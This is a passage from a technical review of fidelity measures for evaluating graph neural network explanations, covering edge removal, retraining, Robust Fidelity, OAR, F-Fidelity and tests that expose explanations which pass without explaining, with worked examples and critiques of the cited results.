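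GCN layers have an optional setting, "cached", that can invalidate the edge-removal test. It is off by default and meant for tasks in which the graph never changes, such as node classification on a single citation network. When it is on, the layer stores the edges and coefficients from its first run and reuses them, even if the input edge list later changes. An evaluator who deletes edges from the input of such a GNN will measure a drop of zero at every removal size, regardless of how the edges are ranked.

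## Distribution shift after removal and the corrected measures

Deleting or silencing edges gives the GNN a graph unlike those it was trained on, a difference known as distribution shift. For example, a Fid- test that keeps only the NO₂ group of a molecule with 31 bonds leaves two bonds, and the GNN was probably not trained on any molecule that small. If its prediction changes, the two bonds may lack the evidence for the original prediction, or the GNN may be unreliable on such a small graph.

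In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) compared the oracle edges of one MUTAG molecule with a wrong explanation that differs from them by ten edges.

| Explanation | Fid+ | Fid- |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle edges | 0.619 | 0.627 |
| Wrong edges | 0.697 | −0.030 |

Removing the oracle edges lowers the probability by almost the same amount as removing everything else. The wrong explanation scores better on both measures. Distribution shift is one possible reason. Another is that the GNN relied on other bonds, which is plausible because the GNNs in this study had a test accuracy of only about 0.82 on MUTAG. The two scores cannot show which reason is correct.

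*GInX-Eval* provides cleaner evidence with a test that deliberately deletes edges in the wrong order. In the synthetic dataset BA-HouseGrid, each graph contains either a house or a grid motif. The "Inverse" ranking puts every edge outside the motif first, so deleting the top-ranked edges removes no evidence about the label, yet the GNN's accuracy still falls.

A random baseline corrects for only part of the distribution shift. Removing the house's six edges from a BA-2Motifs graph leaves the base intact and four nodes with no edges. Removing six random edges usually breaks the base into pieces. Both graphs differ from the GNN's training graphs, but in different ways, so subtracting one drop from the other does not isolate the effect of the lost evidence.

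### Retraining the GNN after removal

One repair is to let the GNN learn from the damaged graphs. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced the idea for image classifiers as remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They deleted the pixels that an explainer ranked highest from every training and test image, trained a new model on what remained, and measured its accuracy. *GInX-Eval* adapts this to graph classification:

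1. Run the explainer on every training and test graph.
2. Delete the top-ranked share t of the edges from all of them, for t = 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
3. At each t, start from the original GNN and continue its training on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure the accuracy of this fine-tuned GNN on the reduced test graphs.

The GInX score is the error rate after this procedure:

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after removing the share t

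A high score means that the fine-tuned GNN cannot do without the removed edges. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put such edges early in the ranking:

EdgeRank = sum over t = 0, 0.1, ..., 0.8 of (1 − t) × ( GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t) )

Suppose the error rate starts at 0.05. With one explainer, the error rate rises to 0.45 after 10% of the edges are removed and to 0.50 after 20%, then stays there. This explainer's EdgeRank is 1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.445. With a second explainer, the error rate stays at 0.05 until half the edges are removed, then jumps to 0.50 at 60%. The second explainer's EdgeRank is 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225.

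Fine-tuning corrects the Inverse result on BA-HouseGrid, so accuracy no longer falls when the uninformative edges are removed first. With the "Truth" ranking, which puts the oracle edges first, accuracy falls sharply after 10% of the edges are removed. By then all the oracle edges are gone, since they make up 6.5% of the total.

The two baselines can also be used to check a benchmark's oracle edges. If accuracy falls under Truth and holds steady under Inverse, the oracle edges carry information about the label that the other edges cannot replace. This happened on all five datasets with oracle edges, although the error rate rose by only about 0.01 on MNISTbin, a dataset of digit images turned into graphs. The paper suggests that the node and edge features matter more there than the connections. The check does not show whether the original GNN used the oracle edges, because it measures what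 a GNN can learn from the remaining data.

A random ranking is harder to tell apart from the true one. On every dataset except Benzene, deleting random edges hurt the fine-tuned GNN about as much as deleting the oracle edges, probably because a motif is easy to break. A BA-2Motifs graph with a house has 26 edges, six of them in the house. If we delete eight edges at random, there is an 8% chance that none of them are in the house.

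This matters for the paper's main finding that random deletion removes more informative edges than Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, PGExplainer and two other methods. GNNExplainer did well, with scores close to both Truth and Random, but this is weak evidence of a good explanation when Truth and Random are nearly equal.

The comparison also depends on how many edges are removed. Some explainers give most edges a score of zero, and the ranking among those edges is arbitrary. *GInX-Eval* therefore compares methods at roughly the size of the oracle explanation, which is 10% of the edges on MUTAG and 30% on BA-2Motifs. For BBBP, a molecular dataset with no oracle edges, it chooses a threshold of 30%.

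Retraining creates a new problem because the new training data depend on the explainer. For example, a GNN may use "cycle" as its default class, as DT+GNN did on BA-2Motifs. A faithful explainer of this GNN could rank house edges first in house graphs and base edges first in cycle graphs. Removing the top-ranked edges would then leave the cycles intact in the cycle graphs and neither motif in the house graphs. The fine-tuned GNN's accuracy can stay at 100% because it only needs to detect cycles. The explanation then gets the worst possible GInX score even though it described the original GNN correctly.

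*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem that earlier work found in ROAR, information leakage, in which the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. A retrained image classifier could learn to recognize a dog from a dog-shaped hole, and its accuracy would suggest that the missing pixels had not mattered.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Testing twelve explainers at nine removal levels requires 108 rounds of fine-tuning for each combination of GNN and dataset, and each explainer must first explain the whole training set. The paper recommends the procedure for validating other measures and oracle explanations, not for routine use.

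### Training on the most or least important edges

Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, also retrain, but they start from random weights and test the new GNN on intact graphs. They train it on only the most important edges in a test called RoMie, and on only the least important ones in a test called RoLie. As the share of edges grows, a good explainer should make accuracy rise quickly in RoMie and slowly in RoLie.

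They draw firm conclusions only when the retrained GNN succeeds. If it learns from 10% of the edges and then classifies intact graphs correctly, those edges must carry information about the label. If it fails, the edges may still be informative, because training may have gone badly or the small training graphs may be too different from the intact test graphs. The GInX score instead counts every loss of accuracy as evidence that the removed edges were informative.

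The two tests can give conflicting results for one explainer. For a GCN on BA-2Motifs, Grad-CAM's accuracy rises quickly in RoMie, which looks like success, but it also rises quickly in RoLie, where a good explainer's accuracy should rise slowly. This happens because Grad-CAM marks only one of the two motifs. The other remains among the "least important" edges, and either motif is enough to separate the two classes.

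Results also changed with the GNN and the dataset. PGExplainer marked both motifs for the GCN on BA-2Motifs but missed one for a GIN. When Rezaei and colleagues added a third class with a triangle motif, PGExplainer did no better than random scores for the GCN. GNNExplainer was close to random in most experiments, as it was in *GInX-Eval*.

Isolated nodes can distort these tests. When an atom in a molecule loses all its bonds, the GNN can still identify its element from its features. Rezaei and colleagues retrained a GNN on graphs with hardly any edges left. Its accuracy was 65% on MUTAG and 85% on ENZYME when they kept the isolated nodes, and 17% and 65% when they removed them. The paper has probably swapped the two datasets, since 17% is chance level for the six classes of ENZYME and far below chance for the two classes of MUTAG. Either way, much of the accuracy came from nodes, although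 the test was meant to measure edges. On datasets without node features, removing isolated nodes made little difference.

Despite the paper's title, its main experiments compare two retraining tests. The disagreement between testing with and without retraining is clearer in *GInX-Eval*. Without retraining, gradient-based methods and Occlusion, which removes parts of the input and records the change, usually ranked above GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer. After retraining, they ranked below both on every dataset except Benzene. Rezaei and colleagues point to a similar result for images, where removing the features with the largest gradients changes the output a lot, but those features do not help a retrained model generalize.

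### Robust Fidelity

A different repair leaves the GNN alone and makes the damage smaller. Zheng and colleagues proposed Robust Fidelity in 2023. It replaces the standard Fid+ and Fid- with averages over random partial removals:

robust Fid+ = average of ( p on the full graph − p after removing a random share α₁ of the explanation )

robust Fid- = average of ( p on the full graph − p on the explanation plus a random share α₂ of the other edges )

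Here p is the probability of the correct class. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the standard measures, while α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 leaves the graph unchanged, so both scores are always zero. Zheng and colleagues use α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9, and average over 50 random samples per graph.

Their theoretical argument assumes that a GNN agrees with the best possible classifier with probability (1/(d + 1))^δ, where d is the number of edges separating the input from the nearest typical graph and δ sets how sensitive the GNN is to this distribution shift. If δ is 0.5, the GNN has a 71% chance of agreeing on a graph one edge away from typical. A molecule cut from 31 bonds to two could be 29 edges away, which would lower the chance to 18%. Under this assumption, and for large graphs with one motif per class, they prove that the difference between robust Fid+ and robust Fid- ranks explanations correctly.

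The measures were tested on explanations made by removing up to 90% of the oracle motif's edges and adding up to 90% of the edges outside it. Each measure was then compared with the edit distance, which is the number of edges that differ from the motif, using the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. Worse explanations should have lower Fid+ and higher Fid−, so the ideal correlations are −1 for Fid+ and 1 for Fid−.

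| GNN | Dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid- | Robust Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN | BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN | MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
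| GIN | BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN | MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

Robust Fidelity is almost perfect in seven of the eight rows, while the standard measures are often close to zero or have the wrong sign. For the GIN on Tree-Grid, every measure ranks the explanations in reverse order.

The GIN's test accuracy was 0.97, higher than the GCN's 0.94, which counts against Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that the GIN generalizes poorly on this dataset because its designers intended it for graph classification. We would expect the pattern in the table if the GIN became more confident in "grid" as grid edges disappeared. For example, it might label any node with unusual surroundings as a grid node, since that is the larger class. The measures would then describe this GIN correctly, and the oracle edges would be the wrong standard for it.

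The same doubt affects the seven good rows, since edit distance also measures agreement with the oracle. The paper cites the perfect correlation between AUROC and edit distance in all eight rows as support for AUROC. But neither measure involves the GNN, so they would agree whatever it had learned.

The result also depends on α₁. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for the GCN's robust Fid+ becomes positive, which is the wrong sign, when α₁ is above 0.2. Zheng and colleagues could see this because they had oracle edges, which someone working with a citation network would not have.

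Small removals also change what the score measures. Suppose removing any of a house's six edges lowers p from 0.95 to 0.35, and each edge has a 10% chance of removal. At least one edge is missing in 47% of the samples, so robust Fid+ is 0.28. A two-edge explanation for which losing either edge has the same effect scores only 0.11, because both edges survive in 81% of the samples. If the GNN still recognizes a house with one edge missing, the six-edge explanation drops to 0.07. Without distribution shift, standard Fid+ would be 0.60 in all three cases. Robust Fid+ therefore partly measures how easily a few missing edges change the GNN's prediction.

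It also keeps the standard measures' bias towards large explanations. The extra computing time is moderate. Evaluating the oracle explanations took 4 to 17 times as long as with standard fidelity, for example about five minutes instead of one for the GCN on MUTAG. The measure needs no training and no access to the GNN's weights.

### OAR and SimOAR

OAR, short for OOD-resistant adversarial robustness, also keeps the original GNN. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution". Fang, Liu and colleagues, in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Their idea is that if an explanation contains what the GNN relies on, changes to the rest of the graph should hardly matter. The procedure is:

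1. Train an autoencoder on the dataset. This is a second neural network that compresses a graph and then tries to reconstruct its edges, so it does badly on graphs unlike those it has seen.
2. Hold the explanation fixed and randomly delete a set number of the other edges. Repeat this to get many altered graphs.
3. Run the GNN on each altered graph and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
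4. Weight each probability by one divided by the autoencoder's reconstruction loss, rescale the weights to add up to one, and take the weighted average.

The closer the average is to the original probability, the better the explanation. Suppose the original probability is 0.95 and three altered graphs get 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, with reconstruction losses of 1, 1 and 4. The weights are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11, so the weighted average is 0.80, compared with a plain average of 0.65. The third graph has less influence on the weighted average because it looks least like the training data.

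Training the autoencoder took 93.7% of OAR's run time on a set of 70,000 graphs made from images of digits. SimOAR is a faster version that leaves out the autoencoder, deletes only a small share of the edges, and takes the plain average. This makes it almost the same as robust Fid-, which also keeps the explanation and deletes a small random share of the other edges. Fang and colleagues recommend SimOAR over OAR, partly because it does not rely on a second opaque network.

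"Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks" ranks six explainers by each measure and compares the rankings with one based on recall, the share of oracle edges that the explanation contains. In the table, "standard removal" means giving the GNN only the explanation, while DSE uses a generative model to fill in the rest of the graph.

| Dataset | Standard removal | DSE | OAR | SimOAR |
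|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TR3 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-sp | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| MUTAG | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The numbers this paper calls Kendall correlations are actually the share of the 15 pairs of explainers that both rankings put in the same order. For standard removal on BA3, 11 of the 15 pairs agree, or 0.73. A random ranking would score about 0.5 on this scale, not 0. Standard removal and DSE are therefore worse than chance on the MNIST-sp digit graphs, and the 0.73 on BA3 shows weaker agreement than a Kendall correlation of 0.73 would.

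The advantage was smaller on node classification, where Fang and colleagues compared the scores of individual explanations. Agreement with recall on BA-Shapes was 0.312 for standard removal and 0.542 for OAR, and on Tree-Grid it was 0.411 and 0.440. If these numbers follow the same formula, both measures are at or below chance on Tree-Grid.

OAR changes only the edges outside the explanation, so it tests whether the explanation is sufficient, not whether it is necessary. An explanation that contains every edge gets a perfect score because there is nothing left to delete. If the GNN relies on redundant evidence, deleting a few edges will not change its output much, so a poor explanation can score almost as well as a good one. Comparing explanations of equal size removes the advantage of including more edges, but not the effect of redundant evidence.

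### F-Fidelity

Zheng and colleagues returned to the problem in 2024 with two criticisms of their own Robust Fidelity. A model may be unreliable even after very small changes to its input, and a fixed share of a large explanation can still be a lot. F-Fidelity combines partial removal with a single round of fine-tuning:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on training inputs with a random share of the elements removed, up to a limit β. The default is 10%.
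2. Run the explainer on the test inputs only.
3. Remove a random share α of the explanation, or of everything else for the Fid- version, but never more than the share β of the whole input. The default for α is 50%.
4. Compare the copy's accuracy before and after, averaging over 50 random removals per input.

Step 3 keeps the test inputs within the range of damage that the copy has learned to handle. With an explanation of size s in an input of size n, the share removed from the explanation is:

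α⁺ = min( α, β × n / s )

The experiments cover images, time series and text but not graphs. For a BA-2Motifs graph with 26 edges, the limit would be 2.6 edges. Half of a six-edge house is three edges, which exceeds the limit, so the test would remove two after rounding down. In a molecule with 31 bonds, it would remove one of the two bonds in an NO₂ group.

Since the random masks do not depend on any explainer, the explainer cannot leak the label through the training data, and one fine-tuned copy of the model works for all explainers. On the Tiny-ImageNet image dataset, comparing two explainers took 7,378 seconds with ROAR and 4,026 with F-Fidelity. At the same rates, ten explainers would take about ten hours with ROAR and a little over two with F-Fidelity.

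To test the measures, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation from an established method, so they knew how the resulting explanations should rank. They then correlated the ranking by noise with the ranking by Fid+, which should give −1 if the measure is correct. The table shows the results for a ResNet, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100 images.

| Source of the explanation | Standard Fid+ | ROAR | Robust Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
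|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |

With Grad-CAM and LayerCAM, ROAR almost always ranked the noisier explanations higher. Only F-Fidelity had the right sign in all three rows, though its correlation of −0.26 is weak. The test does not need oracle explanations, but it assumes that the starting explanation was good and that noise always makes it worse.

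F-Fidelity may also help to find the right size for an explanation, which is normally unknown. Zheng and colleagues prove that with an ideal ranking, the Fid+ version rises until the explanation includes all the most important elements and eventually falls as it takes in less important ones. For example, in a graph with 40 edges, of which six matter equally, the test with default settings removes one important edge from an explanation with the top two edges and three from one with the top six. From the top eight, it removes four edges, of which three are important on average. From the top 20, it still removes four, but on average only 1.2 are important. The score therefore rises up to six edges, levels off and then declines. In their experiments on images of digits, the curves changed more gradually than the theorem predicts, but the size of the digit could still be seen in them.

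### Judging a different model or an unfamiliar graph

The main dispute is whether to retrain the model after removing edges. If evaluators retrain it, they test a different model from the one they wanted to explain, but otherwise they test the original model on kinds of graphs it was not trained on.

If a GNN recognizes a house by its roof triangle alone, a new GNN retrained without those three edges can learn to recognize what is left of the square below. Accuracy would hardly change, so the GInX score would indicate that the roof was uninformative, even though the original GNN relied on it entirely. In an experiment by Rezaei and colleagues, the score partly reflected what the retrained architecture could learn. They used Grad-CAM to explain a GIN on BA-2Motifs, then retrained both a GIN and a GCN on the marked edges. With 30% of the edges, the GCN was much more accurate than the GIN, although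 the edges came from an explanation of the GIN.

Retraining is therefore better suited to questions about what Amara and colleagues call "the phenomenon", such as whether a chemical group carries information about toxicity that the rest of the molecule lacks. It provides at most indirect evidence about a particular GNN.

Zheng and colleagues rule out retraining because evaluators usually have only black-box access to the model, whereas *GInX-Eval* claims that fine-tuning works even for models available only through a programming interface. That is true only if the provider allows fine-tuning, and fine-tuning still changes the model.

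F-Fidelity's fine-tuned copy differs measurably from the original model. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on intact images stayed at 73% for the ResNet but fell from 50% to 47% for a vision transformer. On Boiler, a dataset of sensor readings for detecting faults, one network's accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. Masking more of the input during fine-tuning helped the copy handle missing pixels but made it agree with the original model less often. Zheng and colleagues chose to mask 10% partly to limit this disagreement. An explainer could still lose points for correctly identifying something that the original model relies on but the copy does not.

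Robust Fidelity and OAR avoid this objection by leaving the weights unchanged. But they test only mild damage, and redundant evidence can mask its effect even more easily than the effect of a full removal.

Masking random parts of the input shows how serious distribution shift is before one chooses a fidelity measure. Zheng and colleagues masked a random 10% of each input without retraining. The ResNet's accuracy fell from 73% to 42%, while a text classifier's fell only from 82% to 80%. Standard fidelity ranked the text classifier's explanations almost perfectly, so the more complicated measures could improve little on it. For a GNN, the equivalent check is to delete random edges from the test graphs. Some of the fall in accuracy would come from lost evidence, so on a benchmark with trustworthy oracle edges it is better to delete only edges outside the oracle. If accuracy still falls, as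 it did on BA-HouseGrid, distribution shift is affecting the removal curve.

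## Whether the measures agree and whether they can be satisfied by bad explanations

If removal scores agree with the oracle edges on benchmarks that allow both tests, there is more reason to trust removal scores on graphs without an oracle. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, checked whether the two agree on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules.

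### Agreement among four explainers

Tan and colleagues treat an explanation as a fixed set of edges instead of a ranking, and score it with two percentages:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of predictions that change when they remove the explanation.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of predictions that stay the same when they keep only the explanation.

PN is the accuracy form of Fid+, measured against the GNN's own predictions, and PS is 100% minus the same form of Fid-. The harmonic mean of PN and PS, written F_NS, is therefore the characterization score. The paper that uses F_NS compares explanations with oracle edges using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

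They tested GNNExplainer, CF-GNNExplainer, Gem and their own method, CF². CF-GNNExplainer looks for a small set of edges whose removal changes the prediction, and Gem trains a network to generate explanations.

| Explainer | BA-Shapes, F_NS | BA-Shapes, F1 | Tree-Cycles, F_NS | Tree-Cycles, F1 | Molecules, F_NS | Molecules, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 72.1 | 66.6 | 90.1 | 75.7 | 98.7 | 72.6 |
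| Gem | 56.5 | 64.2 | 46.0 | 57.2 | 79.6 | 54.7 |
| GNNExplainer | 55.9 | 60.1 | 74.8 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 53.2 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 59.1 | 13.9 | 47.4 |

F_NS and F1 rank the four explainers in the same order on every benchmark, so the Kendall and Spearman rank correlations are all 1.00. Tan and colleagues also correlated F_NS with accuracy, the share of edges that an explanation correctly labels as motif or non-motif. These correlations are 1.00 on Tree-Cycles, but 0.66 (Kendall) and 0.79 (Spearman) on the other two datasets.

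Each coefficient compares two rankings of only four methods. Four methods can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated measures would agree perfectly one time in 24. A Kendall correlation of 0.66 means that the rankings differ by one swap of neighbouring methods, and unrelated measures would do at least that well one time in six. Perfect agreement on three benchmarks is unlikely to be luck, but the three results are not independent, since the same four methods explain the same kind of GNN each time.

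The coefficients also compare averages, so they don't show that F_NS can distinguish a good explanation of a single prediction from a bad one. On Tree-Cycles, removing the explanation changed every prediction for all four explainers (PN was 100%), although their precision ranged from 57% to 87%. PS alone therefore determined their order by F_NS.

The choice of benchmarks also makes agreement more likely. For the molecules, Tan and colleagues counted only an NO₂ group on a benzene ring as the cause of mutations, which is a third oracle for this dataset. They kept the 2,301 of 4,337 molecules whose labels fit that rule. Only 448 of the 2,401 mutagenic molecules contain the group. Their GNNs were about 98% accurate on all three benchmarks, but only 69% and 71% accurate on the two datasets without an oracle. The measures therefore agreed where the GNN had probably learned the motif. On a dataset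 like MixMotif, where a GNN can learn to rely on the base, a good measure of faithfulness should disagree with the oracle.

### Scoring an explainer on what it optimizes

CF² had the highest F_NS on every dataset, including those without oracle edges. This is less impressive than it sounds, because CF² optimizes nearly the same quantity. It learns a mask by minimizing:

loss = mask size + λ × ( α × insufficiency + (1 − α) × non-necessity )

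λ sets the weight of the two penalties relative to size, and α, which Tan and colleagues set to 0.6, divides that weight between them. The insufficiency penalty is zero if, on the explanation alone, the predicted class leads the next most probable class by at least 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.3. The non-necessity penalty is zero if, with the explanation removed, the predicted class trails another class by at least 0.5. The penalties are graded versions of PS and PN, so a high F_NS mainly shows that the optimization worked.

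The other explainers also do best on what they optimize. On the molecules, GNNExplainer, which tries to preserve the prediction, had a PS of 97% and a PN of 72%. CF-GNNExplainer, which tries to change it, had a PN of 96% and a PS of 7%. Tan and colleagues take this pattern to support their account of the two kinds of reasoning. We would also expect it if each score simply reflected the explainer's training objective.

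CF² doesn't use the oracle edges, so F1 against them is a more independent test. CF² leads the next-best explainer by 2.5, 7.6 and 3.7 points on F1, compared with 15.6, 15.3 and 16.0 points on F_NS. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that much of the lead on F_NS comes from CF² optimizing for what F_NS measures.

PN and PS do not capture everything we want from an explanation, because they depend on how the GNN behaves on damaged graphs. An optimizer for either measure searches through many such graphs and can select one where the GNN happens to give the right answer for an irrelevant reason. This may have happened with Zheng and colleagues' MUTAG molecule, on which a wrong explanation scored better than the oracle edges.

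Even a perfect optimizer applied to a perfectly behaved model can return an uninformative explanation. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) uses the term "trivial explanations" for subgraphs selected because they reproduce the prediction, and notes that classifiers with different rules can share them. Suppose one classifier labels a graph positive if it contains at least one edge, and another does so only if every node has an edge. For any graph that both label positive, a single edge with its two end nodes is enough to reproduce either prediction. Fid- is zero in both cases, but a user can't tell from the explanation which rule the model follows.

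### Faithfulness measures that disagree with each other

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that different fidelity measures need not agree with one another. It writes all the common measures in one form, as the average change in output over a set of alterations to the graph. The measures differ in which alterations they allow and how they measure the change.

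Changing the set of allowed alterations can provably move the score of the same explanation from one end of the scale to the other. Suppose a GNN labels a graph positive if it contains a house and no grid, and the explanation of one positive graph is its house. Deleting everything else leaves the prediction unchanged, so the house looks perfectly sufficient. If everything else is instead replaced with the part of another graph that lies outside its explanation, and that part contains a grid, the prediction reverses and the house looks insufficient.

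Their experiment gives weaker evidence that this matters in practice. They scored the explanations of three GNNs that select a subgraph and classify from it. When they swapped in the remainder of other graphs and also deleted random edges, LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and GSAT 78. When they deleted only random edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. The order reversed, but the standard deviations were 1 to 3 points, so either lead could be noise.

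Fid+ also doesn't penalise an explanation for including irrelevant edges. Take a one-layer GNN that classifies the node at the end of a long row, so that only the edge from its neighbour matters. An explanation with that edge alone and an explanation with the whole row get the same Fid+, since deleting either one cuts the node off from its neighbour. Robust Fid+ has the same flaw because it deletes each edge with a fixed probability, so the chance of losing the relevant edge doesn't depend on how many others the explanation contains.

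Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead. Deleting one edge always removes the relevant edge from an explanation that contains only that edge, but does so only one time in ten if the explanation also has nine irrelevant edges. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, Robust Fid+ rose only from 18 to 21, while the new score fell from 54 to 34.

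The fixed number of edges to delete should not depend on the size of the graph being explained. Suppose an explanation has two edges, one of them relevant, and the test deletes from it a number of edges equal to 10% of those in the graph. In a graph with 10 edges, it deletes one, which is the relevant edge half the time. In a graph with 20 edges, it deletes both. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set the number from the average graph size in the dataset. F-Fidelity limits removal to a share of each input, so its scores can vary with graph size in the same way when the limit applies.

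They also prove that a perfect score can be uninformative. A GNN is injective if different inputs always lead to different representations, as GIN was designed to be. In such a network, every edge in the computation graph changes the output at least slightly. A strictly sufficient and strictly necessary explanation must therefore be the entire computation graph in node classification, or the entire graph in graph classification, whatever the trained weights are. This applies to measures that register every change in the output probabilities. A measure that counts only changes of class can accept a smaller explanation, but it ignores part of the model's behaviour.

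### Explanations that pass without explaining

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, construct explanations that have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answer. They work with self-explaining GNNs, in which an extractor selects a subgraph as the explanation and a classifier predicts the label from that subgraph.

In their example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the label says whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Each graph also contains exactly one green node and one violet node, with no edges. The self-explaining GNN works as follows:

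1. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes.
2. It selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the violet node otherwise.
3. The classifier has learned that green means "not more blue" and violet means "more blue", and outputs the label accordingly.

The model always predicts the correct label, but its explanation is always a node that appears in every graph, so the node's presence carries no information about the label. The extractor works out the label itself and encodes it in the colour of the node it selects. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five kinds of self-explaining GNN, including GSAT, can reach the lowest possible error this way if some set of nodes appears in every graph and the extractor gives clear-cut scores.

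In a graph with five red nodes and three blue ones, the extractor selects green. If we keep only the green node, the counts are tied at zero, the extractor selects green again, and Fid- is 0. Deleting random edges doesn't change the counts, so robust Fid- is also 0. If we remove the green node, the classifier doesn't receive its code and falls back to a probability of 0.5, so Fid+ is 0.5. The characterization score is 0.67, even though the explanation includes none of the nodes the model counted.

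The researchers then trained such models deliberately, using three self-explaining GNNs and four datasets. They chose a meaningless explanation for each class, such as background pixels in digit images or punctuation in film reviews, and added a penalty that pushed the scores of those nodes towards 1 and all others towards 0. In 11 of the 12 cases, the model's explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 above 92%. Accuracy never fell by more than two points compared with normal training.

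We can use these models to test the measures because we know that their explanations are bad. Azzolin and colleagues count how often each measure rejects these explanations. A sufficiency measure rejects an explanation if at least one of up to 50 allowed alterations changes the prediction, and a necessity measure rejects it if at least one alteration leaves the prediction unchanged. The table shows the percentage of explanations rejected, averaged here over the three GNNs.

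| Dataset | Fid- | Fid+ | Robust Fid- | Robust Fid+ | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 19 | 21 | 6 | – | 48 |
| Digit images | 82 | 50 | 99 | 68 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 50 | 5 | 72 | 63 | 96 |
| Film reviews | 36 | 24 | 8 | – | 55 |

A dash means that the planted explanations had no edges to remove. Every standard measure except robust Fid+ accepts most of the planted explanations on at least one dataset, and robust Fid+ could be tested on only two datasets. Fid+ accepts 95% of the planted explanations on MUTAG, because removing the code usually changes the prediction.

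The last column is the paper's own measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation fixed, removes many different combinations of nodes and edges from the rest of the graph, and records the largest change in the output. In the example, removing four of the five red nodes leaves blue in the majority and reverses the prediction, so the green node is not a sufficient explanation. EST rejected about half of the planted explanations on the two hardest datasets, and its rejection rate rose to about 65% with more attempts.

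EST has two weaknesses that follow from its design. It rejects an explanation after a single odd prediction on an unfamiliar graph, so it can reject good ones. The EST paper accepts this because it argues that a misleading explanation is worse than a false alarm. EST also cannot detect padding. When GSAT was trained normally on film reviews, it returned the entire sentence as the explanation, and EST, Fid- and robust Fid- all rejected 0% of these explanations.

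Models tuned to give short explanations also produced meaningless ones without anyone planting them. On the digit images, a self-explaining GNN called SMGNN classified 87% correctly while highlighting background pixels. EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations, and their AUROC against the digit was 0.43, below chance. GSAT highlighted the digit and scored better on both the oracle comparison, with an AUROC of 0.83, and the removal test, with a rejection rate of 2.4%.

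In a further experiment, the researchers deliberately broke that agreement by training models to output nearly the correct human explanation while also relying on attributes outside it. Such a model would score well on AUROC against oracle edges, which would mislead anyone who took the score as evidence of faithfulness.

The construction needs control over training, since the extractor and the classifier must learn a shared code. GNNExplainer and similar methods explain a frozen GNN, which can't learn such a code with them. The gap in the measures still affects these methods. If a GNN classifies by counting nodes of a certain colour, deleting edges may never change its output, and the edge-removal curve would then be flat for every ranking of the edges.

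### Annotated edges or fidelity

The doubts about fidelity have led some researchers to prefer AUROC. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, study self-explaining GNNs that give a different explanation when they run again on their own explanation. Their remedy lowers the score of each edge according to how much it changed:

new score = first score × ( 1 − η × change between the two runs )

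Negative scores become zero, and η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 gets a corrected score of 0.36, while one whose score falls only from 0.8 to 0.75 gets 0.76, so the more stable edge now ranks above the other.

With GIN as the underlying network, this correction raised AUROC against the annotated edges in all 16 combinations of four self-explaining GNNs and four datasets, by at most 3.9 points. Results were mixed on Fid-, the share of predictions that change when the network is given only the explanation. For a GAT on Mutagenicity, AUROC rose from 0.917 to 0.931, but Fid- also rose, from 0.37% to 1.22%. The two measures disagree about whether the correction helped, and Tai and colleagues side with AUROC for two reasons.

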